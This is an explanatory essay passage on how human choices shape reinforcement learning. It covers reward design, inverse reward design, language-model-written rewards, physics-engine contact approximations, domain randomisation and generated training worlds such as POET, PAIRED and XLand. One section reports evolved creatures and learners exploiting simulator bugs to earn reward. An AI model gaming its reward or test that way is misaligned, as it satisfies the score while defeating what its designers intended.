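Most designers find their weights by trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners said they had designed their most recent reward this way. The researchers also watched 30 people design rewards by trial and error, giving each an hour to train a program on a small game called Hungry Thirsty.

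The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The program should avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have simply given 1 point whenever the program isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, a reward that every algorithm on offer could learn from.

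| What participants did | Share |
|---|---|
| Added shaping, although they didn't need it | 97% |
| Wrote a reward that worked with food and water in neighbouring corners | 83% |
| Wrote a reward that worked for every placement | 47% |
| Ranked situations by how good each one seemed | 83% |
| Noted that rewards accumulate over time | 30% |

One participant thought being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35, and being both got −1. The best strategy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking sounds sensible. A program that does this can collect up to 60 points, at 0.3 a step, without eating. If it goes for food, it risks becoming thirsty and losing a point for each step it is both hungry and thirsty on the way back.

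The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates, so many of them had less experience than the engineers behind a project like OpenAI Five. They also had only an hour, but their game was far simpler than Dota 2, and they had to choose just four numbers.

Trial and error also adapted the rewards to particular learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues tested the rewards of 22 participants who had each tried several and submitted one that worked for at least the easy placements. Fifteen had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained programs with 5,196 rewards and ranked the results. When they changed the discount factor, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between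 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical.

A reward weight that designers found by trial and error may reflect a quirk of the algorithm rather than their beliefs about the task. This is less of a concern for OpenAI Five, because its designers set most of its reward weights at the start and did not change them later.

### Reading a reward as evidence

Designers often write down a reward that differs from what they mean, so a program might do better not to take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environment they had in mind. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), describes the true reward as something the designer knows only implicitly.

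In their example, an engineer named Alice trains a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training area has no lava, so her reward doesn't mention it. If the robot later encounters lava on the shortest route and follows the reward literally, it will go straight through.

Inverse reward design starts from a model of how Alice chooses her reward:

*P*(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(*β* × *w*\* · *φ̃*)

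Here *w̃* stands for the weights she wrote, *w*\* for the true weights she has in mind and *M̃* for the training environment. Her written reward produces behaviour there with average feature totals *φ̃*, such as the number of steps on grass. The product *w*\* · *φ̃* measures how much she would like this behaviour, and *β* expresses how good she is at designing rewards. Under this model, people tend to write rewards that work well where they tested them. The robot then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to infer the likely true weights from the written ones.

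Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to two possibilities: Alice doesn't mind lava, or each step on it is as bad as losing 10 points. Her training area had no lava, so she would have been equally likely to write the same reward in both cases, and the odds stay at 50–50. The robot has learned that she dislikes grass but remains uncertain about lava. If it plans cautiously, by giving weight to the worse possibilities, it will go around the lava.

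The method can also help when sensors give conflicting readings. In another test, one sensor read some squares as grass and another read them as the target, although the two had always matched in training. A robot that followed its reward function literally went to these squares because its reward happened to depend on the second sensor. The robot with inverse reward design went to a square that both sensors read as the target.

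These tests of inverse reward design took place in a small grid world, and the method requires a description of the training environment and a set of rewards that the designer might have meant. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the method's central assumption, because many participants wrote rewards that worked for some placements of food and water but not others. Inverse reward design also gives a program an explicit but crude human model, in the form of an equation for how a person chooses a reward. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five received no such model, so they would have had to infer anything they knew about their designers.

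### Rewards written by language models

A language model, rather than a person, can write the reward function. Eureka, which researchers from Nvidia and several universities presented in 2023, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of its simulated environment. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as code, and Eureka used each to train a robot in simulation. It then gave GPT-4 a report of the results and prompted it for improved versions.

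When GPT-4 writes a robot's reward function, the robot can learn entirely from its own attempts, without human examples. But GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, including explanations of physics, robotics papers and other people's reward functions. If the task is to spin a pen in a robot hand, GPT-4 may reward fast rotation and penalise dropping the pen, even if nobody on the project suggested either. Human data therefore influences the robot's behaviour through the reward.

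Eureka needs many training runs to compare its candidates, which is impractical where trials are expensive or dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, present a method called EARS that designs a reward before any training takes place. It has two stages:

1. Two language models hold a conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They agree on a few measurable features and write code to compute them. For rules on pandemic lockdowns, these might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity.
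2. EARS makes up pairs of outcomes by choosing values for these features. A person or a language model says which outcome is better, and EARS finds weights that agree with the answers.

Suppose the choice is between ten fewer critical cases and twenty fewer days of strict lockdown, with everything else equal. Choosing fewer cases implies that one case counts for more than two days of lockdown. This is an exchange rate like those in OpenAI Five's reward. But if a language model makes the choice, the rate may come from its training text rather than from the judgment of anyone on the project.

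Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS with Google's Gemini 3 on lockdown rules, insulin doses for people with diabetes, and highway driving. They compared how the resulting rewards and a known "true" reward ranked 500 sequences of events. EARS's rewards ranked them more like the true reward did than rewards a language model wrote directly. Surprisingly, giving the model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better agreement than giving it none.

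The model may have relied on its own assumptions about what people want from a lockdown or a driver, regardless of the description. Or it may have understood the description but been bad at choosing numbers, as many of Booth's participants were. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by describing goals that contradict common human preferences, such as a driver who should arrive as late as possible, and checking whether the errors favour what people normally want.

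## Physics engines as models made by people

When a robot trains in simulation, a physics engine calculates how objects move when forces act on them, and the reward only scores the result. Unlike the exact simulator for Go, a physics engine only approximates nature. Its programmers choose the approximations, and the robot can learn the errors in those approximations along with the physics.

### What an engine computes at each step

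A physics engine moves simulated time forward in small steps, often of a few milliseconds. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, divide each step into three stages:

1. Collision detection finds which objects touch or overlap, and by how much.
2. A solver calculates the forces between touching objects.
3. Integration uses all the forces to update velocities and positions.

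The velocity update follows from Newton's laws:

*M*(*v*ₜ₊₁ − *v*ₜ) = (*τ* − *b*)Δ*t* + *J*ᵀ*λ*

*M* describes the masses and how they are distributed, *v* the velocities, *τ* the motor forces, and *b* gravity and the effects of rotation. Δ*t* is the length of the step. The contact impulses *λ* are forces multiplied by time, and *J* relates the contact points to the robot's joints. For a single block, the equation means that mass times change in velocity equals force times time.

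Engines can compute everything except *λ* quickly and reliably. Contact is harder, even after modellers have assumed that objects are perfectly rigid and touch at points. Three principles then apply. Objects can push each other only while they touch, friction can't exceed the pressing force times a friction coefficient *μ*, and sliding friction acts directly against the motion. Satisfying all three at once is slow and sometimes fails, so most engines relax at least one:

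| Approach | Engines | Simplification | Effect on a sliding cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid friction | Bullet, PhysX, ODE, DART | Friction has a four-sided limit instead of a circular one | Drifts sideways |
| Convex contact | MuJoCo, Drake | Objects can push while they separate | Hovers or bounces slightly |
| RaiSim's method | RaiSim | Friction may not directly oppose the motion | Loses too little energy |

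With convex contact, a sliding cube floats above the surface at a height of Δ*t* × *μ* × speed, where Δ*t* is the time step and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. Under the exact principles, this gap would be zero. At 1 metre per second with *μ* = 0.4, it is 0.4 mm for a 1-millisecond step and 4 mm for a 10-millisecond step. Shorter steps reduce the error but take more computing, and Le Lidec and colleagues write that researchers still disagree about whether the error matters for robots.

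The solver adds errors of its own. Many engines correct one contact at a time and stop after a fixed number of rounds. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000-kilogram cube resting on a one-gram cube, solvers of this kind failed, while some that handled all the contacts together worked. Solvers can also compute different forces for a cube at rest, because many combinations of forces at its corners keep it still. The motion is the same, but a simulated force sensor under one corner would give different readings.

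MuJoCo, a physics engine popular for reinforcement learning, makes every contact slightly soft. Le Lidec and colleagues argue that its default softness has no physical justification and serves only to make the calculation easier.

### A ball that should not bounce

Suppose a ball of wet clay should stop dead when it lands. It arrives at 2 metres per second, and the engine uses steps of 4 milliseconds, so the ball moves 8 mm per step. The engine checks for contact only once per step, and by then the ball may be 4 mm inside the floor. A common remedy gives it an upward speed of

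*k* × overlap / Δ*t*

where *k* is the fraction of the overlap to remove in one step. With *k* = 1, the speed is 4 mm / 4 ms, or 1 metre per second, and the ball jumps about 5 cm into the air. With *k* = 0.2, it starts upwards at 0.2 metres per second and slows as the overlap shrinks. It hardly leaves the floor, but it spends many steps partly inside it. Both settings are defensible, since one keeps solid objects apart and the other avoids adding energy.

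The same choice can determine whether a robot succeeds. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, examined RoboTwin, a set of simulated robot tasks that runs on PhysX. In one trial, the robot correctly placed a can in a basket. The can's speed then rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single step, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the program recorded a failure.

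PhysX's collision detection had treated very small triangles as having no area. Pieces of the thin basket wall fell below its threshold, so the engine calculated an overlap of about 2 cm where the can and the wall did not touch. It then removed this imaginary overlap in one step. To compare engines, Zhou and colleagues placed the can, without a robot, at 300 positions inside the basket where it started with an overlap:

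| Engine and setting | Can thrown out | Exit speed (m/s) | Time to remove the overlap (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 2.6 |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 16.5 |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 169 |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 | 38.6 |
| MuJoCo, faster correction | 42% | 1.99 | 10.6 |

MuJoCo's default looks more realistic here mainly because it removes overlaps slowly. When the researchers sped up the removal, MuJoCo threw out far more cans. Slow removal also caused failures in PhysX. When the researchers kept its limit of 1 metre per second on throughout, one AI model's success rate at another basket task fell from 90% to 50%. Lowering the triangle threshold, as a later version of PhysX does, worked better. The same model then succeeded in 98 of 100 trials on five container tasks, up from 89, and its results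 on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

Zhou and colleagues studied how the error affected tests, but it could also affect training. A robot trained in the faulty engine might learn to keep cans away from a basket's walls because they stay in the basket more often that way. This habit would come from a threshold in the code and be of little use with a real basket.

### Engines compared with real impacts

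In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), Acosta, Yang and Posa compared three engines with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They tuned each engine's friction, stiffness and damping to match the tosses as closely as possible. At the time, Drake used a different contact model from the one Le Lidec and colleagues later described.

| Engine | Average position error, % of cube width | Average rotation error | Best friction coefficient |
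|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.22 |

These are good results for a tumbling cube, although the errors varied a lot between tosses. The simulated cube bounced too little in Drake and Bullet, so it occasionally slid where the real one bounced and landed on another face.

The researchers measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting the table, but Bullet worked best with twice that value and Drake with just over half of it. Each fitted value probably compensates for other errors in the engine's contact model. A robot trained in the tuned Bullet would practise on a surface with twice the real friction, because that makes the overall motion more realistic.

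Acosta and colleagues also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Both engines predicted the vertical speed of Cassie's pelvis well over the 50 milliseconds around landing. They did worse when the robot landed on the backs of its feet. This may be because the engines represent contact at single points, which can't resist twisting, whereas a real foot touches the ground over an area.

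The researchers left Bullet out of the Cassie comparison because it couldn't model how spinning motors and gears resist changes in speed. They also gave the engines measured motor forces rather than the forces the controller had requested, because real motors respond with a delay. A robot in training only sends commands, so its simulator also has to model that delay.

An engine may sometimes have no single correct motion to reproduce. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) explains that a real robot vibrates when it hits something, and that contacts planned for the same instant may happen at slightly different times. The motion just after impact therefore varies unpredictably between repetitions.

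Acosta and colleagues conclude that physics engines are good enough for much work on controllers, and that many settings give similar accuracy. The choice of contact model matters more on difficult ground. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot whose controller repeatedly planned its next movements. On flat ground with good grip, the robot walked at nearly the same speed under every contact model. On slippery ground with 10-centimetre bumps, its speed differed significantly between models. They had no real robot to compare it with, so the experiment doesn't show which model was right.

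### Learners that exploit the errors

Small errors in a physics engine can become important in training, because a learner keeps whatever earns reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples from artificial evolution, the method that produced Blondie24. In one from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. Some of those he selected for swimming evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them energy with no physical source and sent them through the water at impossible speeds.

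His simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. A weight on a frictionless spring shows how this can create energy. Its energy should never change, but the simplest version of Euler's method multiplies it at every step by

1 + (*ω*Δ*t*)²

where *ω* measures how fast the weight oscillates. If *ω*Δ*t* is 0.01, the energy grows by 1% in 100 steps, which is easy to overlook. If the weight moves ten times as fast, it has 2.7 times its original energy after 100 steps. Sims's method worked well for ordinary movement, but evolution favoured the rapid movement for which it failed.

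Sims also selected creatures for jumping, and some evolved to hit two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air. In a later project by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator took longer time steps for soft robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the robots sank into the ground before the engine detected the contact. The engine then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor.

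None of these creatures had human examples, and nobody intended to teach them these tricks. The tricks exploited errors in code that people had written, and the scoring rewarded them. Both groups then corrected their simulators, and Sims's creatures went on to evolve ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

### Domain randomisation and the Rubik's cube hand

Developers can make a robot less dependent on one engine's errors through domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated physics during training. If friction, mass and motor delay change between attempts, a strategy that works only at one setting earns less reward than one that works across the range.

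*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot hand that OpenAI researchers trained entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to learn to turn them without dropping the cube.

The robot hand's control network trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, in a version of MuJoCo that the researchers had adapted. They built the Rubik's cube from 26 pieces and bevelled the edges, because sharp edges made it too hard to turn. They also added simulated tendons and pulleys to the fingers. In the real robot hand, as in a human one, the segment nearer the palm bends before the fingertip does. The model therefore contained some information about human anatomy, but that information came from the robot the researchers were simulating.

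In the team's earlier work, people had chosen the range for each physical property. For the cube, a procedure called automatic domain randomisation adjusted the ranges during training. Each property *λᵢ*, such as friction, takes a random value between a lower limit *φᵢᴸ* and an upper limit *φᵢᴴ*, with every value in between equally likely. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Set one property to one of its limits and draw the others at random from their ranges.
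2. Measure how many goals the hand achieves under these conditions.
3. After enough trials at that limit, widen the range by a fixed amount if the average is above an upper threshold.
4. Narrow it by the same amount if the average is below a lower threshold.

Suppose friction starts at exactly 1.0 and the step is 0.1. If the hand does well at the upper limit, the range becomes 1.0 to 1.1. The next tests of that limit use 1.1, and the range keeps growing as long as the hand does well.

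Akkaya and colleagues compared training methods on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one target position after another. Each attempt ended after 50 successes at most, and they tried each trained network ten times on the real robot:

| Ranges during training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, about the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
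| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The network with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation than the automatic one with the same training time, but much worse on the robot, so success in a simulator can be a poor guide to performance in reality. The comparison is a little unfair to manual tuning, because the hand-set ranges dated from the earlier project and the researchers had since changed the hardware. A network with such ranges averaged 18.8 successes on the robot in that project, but the same network averaged only 4.0 on the modified hardware.

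Randomisation mattered even more for the network that located the cube in camera images. It raised the average error in estimating the cube's orientation from about 4° to 6.5° in simulation, but reduced it from 129° to 7.8° with real cameras.

The automatic procedure removed much of the manual tuning, but people still decided a lot:

- They chose which properties varied, including friction, gravity, the sizes of objects, motor delay, slack in the gears and sensor noise.
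- They chose the starting values for the control network, using measurements of the real hand.
- They set the success thresholds and the size of each change.
- They let each property vary independently, so the procedure couldn't learn that two of them usually change together.
- They chose MuJoCo, so every randomised world shared its basic method of calculating contact.

The researchers also added random disturbances from untrained networks to represent physical effects they had not modeled. These disturbances could make the hand more robust, but they couldn't teach it the correct form of those effects.

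### Separating physics from approximations

A robot trained in a physics engine may learn that heavy objects need more force, which is true in nature and in any reasonable engine. It may also learn that a sliding box floats slightly above the floor, which is true only with certain contact models. The floating box comes from the modellers' approximations rather than from physics, but the robot learns both things in the same training and may use the same parts of its network for both.

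To help separate knowledge of physics from habits that reflect an engine's approximations, researchers could train identical systems in PhysX and MuJoCo and test each in the other engine. A habit that helps only in the engine where it developed probably reflects an approximation. One that helps in both may be knowledge of physics, but the engines could share a mistake. For example, Cassie's feet were modeled as points in both Drake and MuJoCo. The final test therefore has to use real objects.

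These traces contain little about human minds. Someone who knows other physics engines can infer that MuJoCo's designers accepted some inaccuracy for speed and reliability. A robot trained only in MuJoCo cannot infer this because it has no other engine to compare it with, just as a program trained only on modern chess cannot compare it with shatranj.

### Learned simulators and Sutton's objection

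Developers can train a simulator on recordings of the real world instead of writing all the equations. This reduces the human approximations that come from the equations, but the recordings don't cover everything. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, warns that learned simulators are always approximate and can fail badly outside their training data. MuZero's learned model was likewise least accurate for actions the program rarely chose.

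A hybrid simulator combines a physics engine with a network trained to correct the engine's errors. Acosta and colleagues cite some success with this approach for impacts, but also evidence that stiff contacts, where a tiny change in position causes a large change in force, are hard to learn.

Recordings can also bring human data back into training. If a simulator learns from videos of people cooking, it learns how people handle pans as well as how pans move. Motion capture would affect a humanoid robot more directly, because a reward for matching a recorded walk would make human movement part of the goal, even if the robot practised only in a physics engine. Many current robot systems also depend on human text and pictures. Zhou and colleagues note that vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements, adapt large pretrained networks, and these usually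 learn from such data.

Richard Sutton objects to simulators more generally. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a summary of a podcast interview, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Jeen contrasts this with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which is that neural networks will continue to converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

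Sutton and Javed are probably right that no simulator will match the whole world, but many tasks don't need a complete one. OpenAI's robot hand turned real objects after training in an engine with known errors, because the simulator only had to represent a hand and a cube well enough. A simulator's gaps are a more serious problem for a system meant to discover things its designers don't know. If the designers left a physical effect out of the simulator, the system can't discover it there, however long it trains.

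Sutton's view is therefore hard to reconcile with David Silver's plans for Ineffable Intelligence if the world built to train its system turns out to be a simulator.

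## Human choices in generated and open-ended training worlds

OpenAI's robot hand practised with a block and a cube in simulation, but a system meant to acquire general skills needs far more tasks than people can build by hand, so developers often use procedural generation. In this method, a program makes the levels or tasks, usually by combining parts at random. In open-ended training, the set of tasks also keeps changing as the learner improves, and there is no final task.

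People design the generator, which determines which worlds are possible. They also design at least the principle behind the curriculum, the order and mix of tasks that determines which of those worlds the learner meets. Their influence might still fade if the worlds are varied enough, since no single world would matter much.

### Counting the worlds a generator can make

Suppose a program builds obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has 20 positions, and each position holds flat ground, a stump of one of five heights or a gap of one of four widths. With ten options per position, there are 10²⁰ possible courses, far more than any learner could try. None has a low ceiling, because the program's designers didn't include ceilings among the options.

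If the programmer adds one kind of ceiling, the number of possible courses rises to 11²⁰, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. About 85% of these have at least one ceiling, so the old generator could never have produced them.

Most of the original courses would also be useless to a beginner. If the walker can manage only flat ground and the lowest stump, it can finish 2²⁰ courses, or about a million. Another 84 million or so have exactly one obstacle that it can't yet manage, which probably makes them good practice. The curriculum has to find these courses, because they make up less than one in a trillion and random choice would almost never pick one.

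### POET

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) used a generator much like this one. In POET, a few numbers set each course's ranges of stump height, gap width and step height, its number of steps, and the roughness of its ground. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then creates new courses by making small random changes to old ones. For example, it can change the limits on stump height by 0.2, up to a maximum of 5.

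Each course has its own walker. When a walker scores at least 200, POET can make altered copies of its course, and it keeps a copy only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. Among the copies that pass, it favours those least like earlier courses. It also tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

No one specified the order in which POET presented obstacles, and the order it produced worked well. POET's walkers crossed three of its hard courses that new walkers trained directly on them could not. In five attempts at each course, the new walkers scored at most 39.6, while a solution required 230. They had learned to stop in front of obstacles because falling carried a 100-point penalty.

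Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) report in *Enhanced POET* that the original system stopped adding new solvable challenges after around 20,000 rounds, because its hand-picked numbers allowed only a few kinds of obstacle. They replaced these numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The network can grow more complex, and the improved system was still finding new challenges after 60,000 rounds.

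The researchers also replaced their hand-made definition of a novel course with one based on how the course ranks all the walkers. A walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on flat ground but first among tall stumps, so a course with stumps counts as new if it produces an unfamiliar ranking. The ranking can be computed without any information about the stumps. On the old courses, the new definition produced the same variety as the hand-made one but took 82% more computation.

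Researchers compared POET with an obvious hand-designed curriculum, which raised the ground in small steps from flat to the full height of a difficult course. The hand-designed curriculum did much worse on courses from the middle and end of a POET run. POET therefore found useful sequences of tasks that its designers had not known how to specify.

The designers still set the limits of the world. A function that returns one height for each position can't describe a tunnel or an overhang, so even the improved POET's courses have no ceilings. Wang and colleagues expected POET to run out of new obstacle courses eventually, and they attributed this to the domain rather than the algorithm.

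### PAIRED

POET's researchers chose the scores of 50 and 300 that separate suitable courses from unsuitable ones. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced such thresholds with a comparison between two learners. In their method, PAIRED, one network builds a maze by placing a start, a goal and blocks on a grid. The main learner and a second learner both try to solve it, and the builder's reward is the regret:

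regret = second learner's score − main learner's score

If the goal is unreachable, both learners score 0 and so does the builder. If both find the maze easy and score 0.9, the regret is again 0. A maze on which the second learner scores 0.8 and the main learner 0.1 gives the builder 0.7. Since faster solutions score higher, the builder scores highest with the easiest maze that the main learner still fails. As the main learner improves, the builder has to make harder mazes.

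Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes that a person had designed and that none of them had seen. These are the success rates on two difficult mazes, with ten trials for each of five training runs:

| Training mazes | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks placed at random | 0% | 0% |
| Builder rewarded only when the learner does badly | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Randomly placed blocks rarely form walls, and a builder rewarded whenever the agent fails tends to make the goal unreachable. PAIRED avoids both problems without requiring people to set a difficulty threshold. People still supplied the grid, the blocks, the task of reaching a goal and the extra reward for reaching it quickly. Dennis and colleagues intend developers to provide an environment with free parameters, which the algorithm then sets.

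### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's XLand is a much richer world, in which up to three players move around a three-dimensional landscape. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how a program assembles the landscape from ready-made tiles, including ramps, and adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three seconds.

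XLand also generates the goals, in a small formal language. Its basic statements say that one thing is near, on, seeing or holding another, or that it isn't. A goal combines such statements with "and" and "or". Hide and seek, for example, needs only two goals:

- Seeker: *see(me, opponent)*
- Hider: *not(see(opponent, me))*

A player earns 1 point for every moment in which its goal holds. If each goal has three alternatives of three statements each, drawn from about 200 basic statements, the language can express more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. A landscape of 9 by 9 tiles can take more than 10¹⁶ forms.

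Some very simple games are still missing. The reward depends only on the current situation, so no goal can require a player to touch the cube first and then the sphere. Goals also cannot involve weight or temperature.

The curriculum compares ten attempts at a task by the agent with ten by a player that moves at random. It rejects the task if the agent already does well, if the agent can't reliably beat random play, or if random play is good enough. Several agents train at once, each with its own thresholds, which change during training. An agent that does better on a set of validation tasks passes a slightly altered copy of its settings to a weaker one. Removing task selection reduced performance by about 65% in one comparison.

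People decided what this procedure should improve, even though it looks automatic. Stooke and colleagues limited the validation games to goals "logically simple enough for quick human understanding". They also designed part of the agent's network around the goal language, so that it estimates the value of each alternative in a goal separately. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve.

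In 2023 DeepMind followed this with AdA (Adaptive Agent), trained in an extended version of XLand with rules that transform objects. For instance, a black cube and a yellow sphere might turn into a purple pyramid when they touch. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. AdA's curriculum chose tasks either by comparing the agent with one that did nothing or by favouring tasks with high estimated regret, as PAIRED does. AdA adapted to new tasks in this world about as quickly as human players.

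The transformation rules also make order matter, since a player who needs the pyramid must first create it. The researchers added these rules themselves, and the original XLand could have generated tasks forever without producing one.

### Kinetix

Kinetix, which Michael Matthews, Michael Beukman and colleagues at the University of Oxford presented in 2024, generates two-dimensional physics puzzles. Its levels consist of circles and polygons with joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. This goal can involve walking, driving or throwing, depending on what the green shape is attached to in each level.

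Its curriculum favours levels with a high value of

*p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the agent's success rate. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores 0. The trained agent could solve some levels that people had designed and it had never seen. After further practice on particular levels, it did much better than agents trained on them from scratch, which the researchers called tabula rasa. The agent had therefore brought something useful from the generated levels, though no person had shown it how to solve one.

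These are the main human choices in the five systems:

| System | Building blocks | Goals | Measure of difficulty | Tasks it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Stumps, gaps, steps, rough ground | Move forward efficiently without falling | The walker's score | Scores below 50 or above 300 |
| PAIRED | Blocks on a grid | Reach a square quickly | Difference between two learners | Mazes both solve or both fail |
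| XLand | Tiles, coloured objects, gadgets | Combinations of near, on, seeing and holding | The agent's score against random play | Mastered, hopeless or solvable at random |
| AdA | XLand's parts and rules that transform objects | Similar to XLand's | Comparison with doing nothing, or estimated regret | Tasks with little left to learn |
| Kinetix | Shapes, joints, motors, thrusters | Green touches blue but not red | Success rate | Levels always or never solved |

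### Which tasks are worth learning

Most of Ludi's random board games were unplayable. A generator can also produce an endless supply of tasks that are solvable and moderately difficult but teach almost nothing new, which researchers call the problem of interestingness.

One response is to measure learning progress, for example as the change in an agent's success rate over a recent period. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses such a measure to pick the tasks where the learning curve is steepest. If success at jumping a gap has risen from 20% to 35%, the progress is 15 points. Success stays at 0% on an impossible task and at 100% on a mastered one, so the agent makes no progress on either and the curriculum doesn't include them.

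Suppose, however, that an agent in a crafting game can already collect six stones. Learning to collect seven may show the same 15 points of progress as learning to build a first tool, and so may learning to collect eight after that. Learning progress can't distinguish the two kinds of task, so the agent could spend its whole training learning to collect more and more stones.

OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and three of POET's researchers introduced in 2023, uses a language model instead. The model receives a list of tasks the agent does well and predicts which others people would find interesting. It would probably reject the seventh stone and accept the tool. OMNI combines these predictions with learning progress, which worked better than learning progress alone in the researchers' tests. The tests favoured OMNI because the researchers had filled the task list with repetitive tasks they considered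 boring.

When a curriculum selects tasks by learning progress, people choose the possible tasks, the definition of success and the period over which to measure progress, but these choices aren't human data. OMNI adds a language model's judgment of which tasks are interesting. The language model learned this from human text, so the curriculum contains a rough model of what people find interesting. That model affects the agent only by changing how much it practices each task.

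### Worlds from language models, solved problems and video

More recent methods use language models to create the training world as well as to choose the tasks. In a 2024 extension of OMNI, a language model writes the code for new environments and their rewards. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, a system that trains language-model agents for office work and customer service. Another language model simulates the company's software, so Simia doesn't need code for the environment.

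If the agent requests a customer's record, for example, the simulating model makes up an email address, a date of birth and a membership level that fit the conversation so far. At the end, it decides whether the agent succeeded and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning in these simulations raised one model's average score on office tasks from 42.6% to 49.6%. Another model's score on airline and retail tasks rose only from 49.3% to 51.0%. Both models had first learned from example sessions written by stronger language models.

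The only fixed rules in Simia's world are the tool descriptions and policies in its instructions. The model predicts whatever these leave open, such as how an airline's database responds to an odd request. If a prediction is wrong, the agent can learn the mistake, as a robot can learn a physics engine's errors, and the same model may then reward the agent for it.

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, avoid this by starting from a mathematical problem that a conventional program has already solved. Suppose the problem is how much stock to order each week. A language model turns it into a business with a database and tools, using a passage from a real document for the setting. The agent has to find out about demand through the tools and then place its orders. Its reward is

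(agent's result − result of a simple default plan) / (best possible result − result of the default plan)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the default plan earns $100, the best plan $200 and the agent $160, the reward is 0.6. No language model judges the outcome. The researchers made 3,300 such environments for a few cents each. Training on them raised a model's average score on five kinds of problem from 0.204 to 0.815, although it had scored 0.962 from the start when the same problems were written out in full. It had mostly needed to learn how to gather information and plan over many steps.

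A generator can also learn from video. DeepMind's Genie (2024) learned from recordings of platform games to predict the next image after each action, and Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a world that a user can move through. Nobody lists the parts of these worlds in advance, but game designers and people filming decided what the videos would show, and the generator reproduces the patterns in their choices.

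The methods differ in their use of human data:

| Method | Human data behind the worlds or tasks |
|---|---|
| POET, PAIRED, XLand, AdA, Kinetix | None |
| OMNI | Text that trained the language model |
| Simia | Text that trained the language models, and example sessions |
| Shen and colleagues' method | Text that trained the language model, and real documents |
| Genie | Video recordings |

Li and colleagues and Shen and colleagues also use language models as agents, so the agents had learned from human text before they entered these worlds. A learner that started with random parameters could practise in a Genie world without human examples to copy, but human data would still determine what it found there.

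### Tasks outside the generator's range

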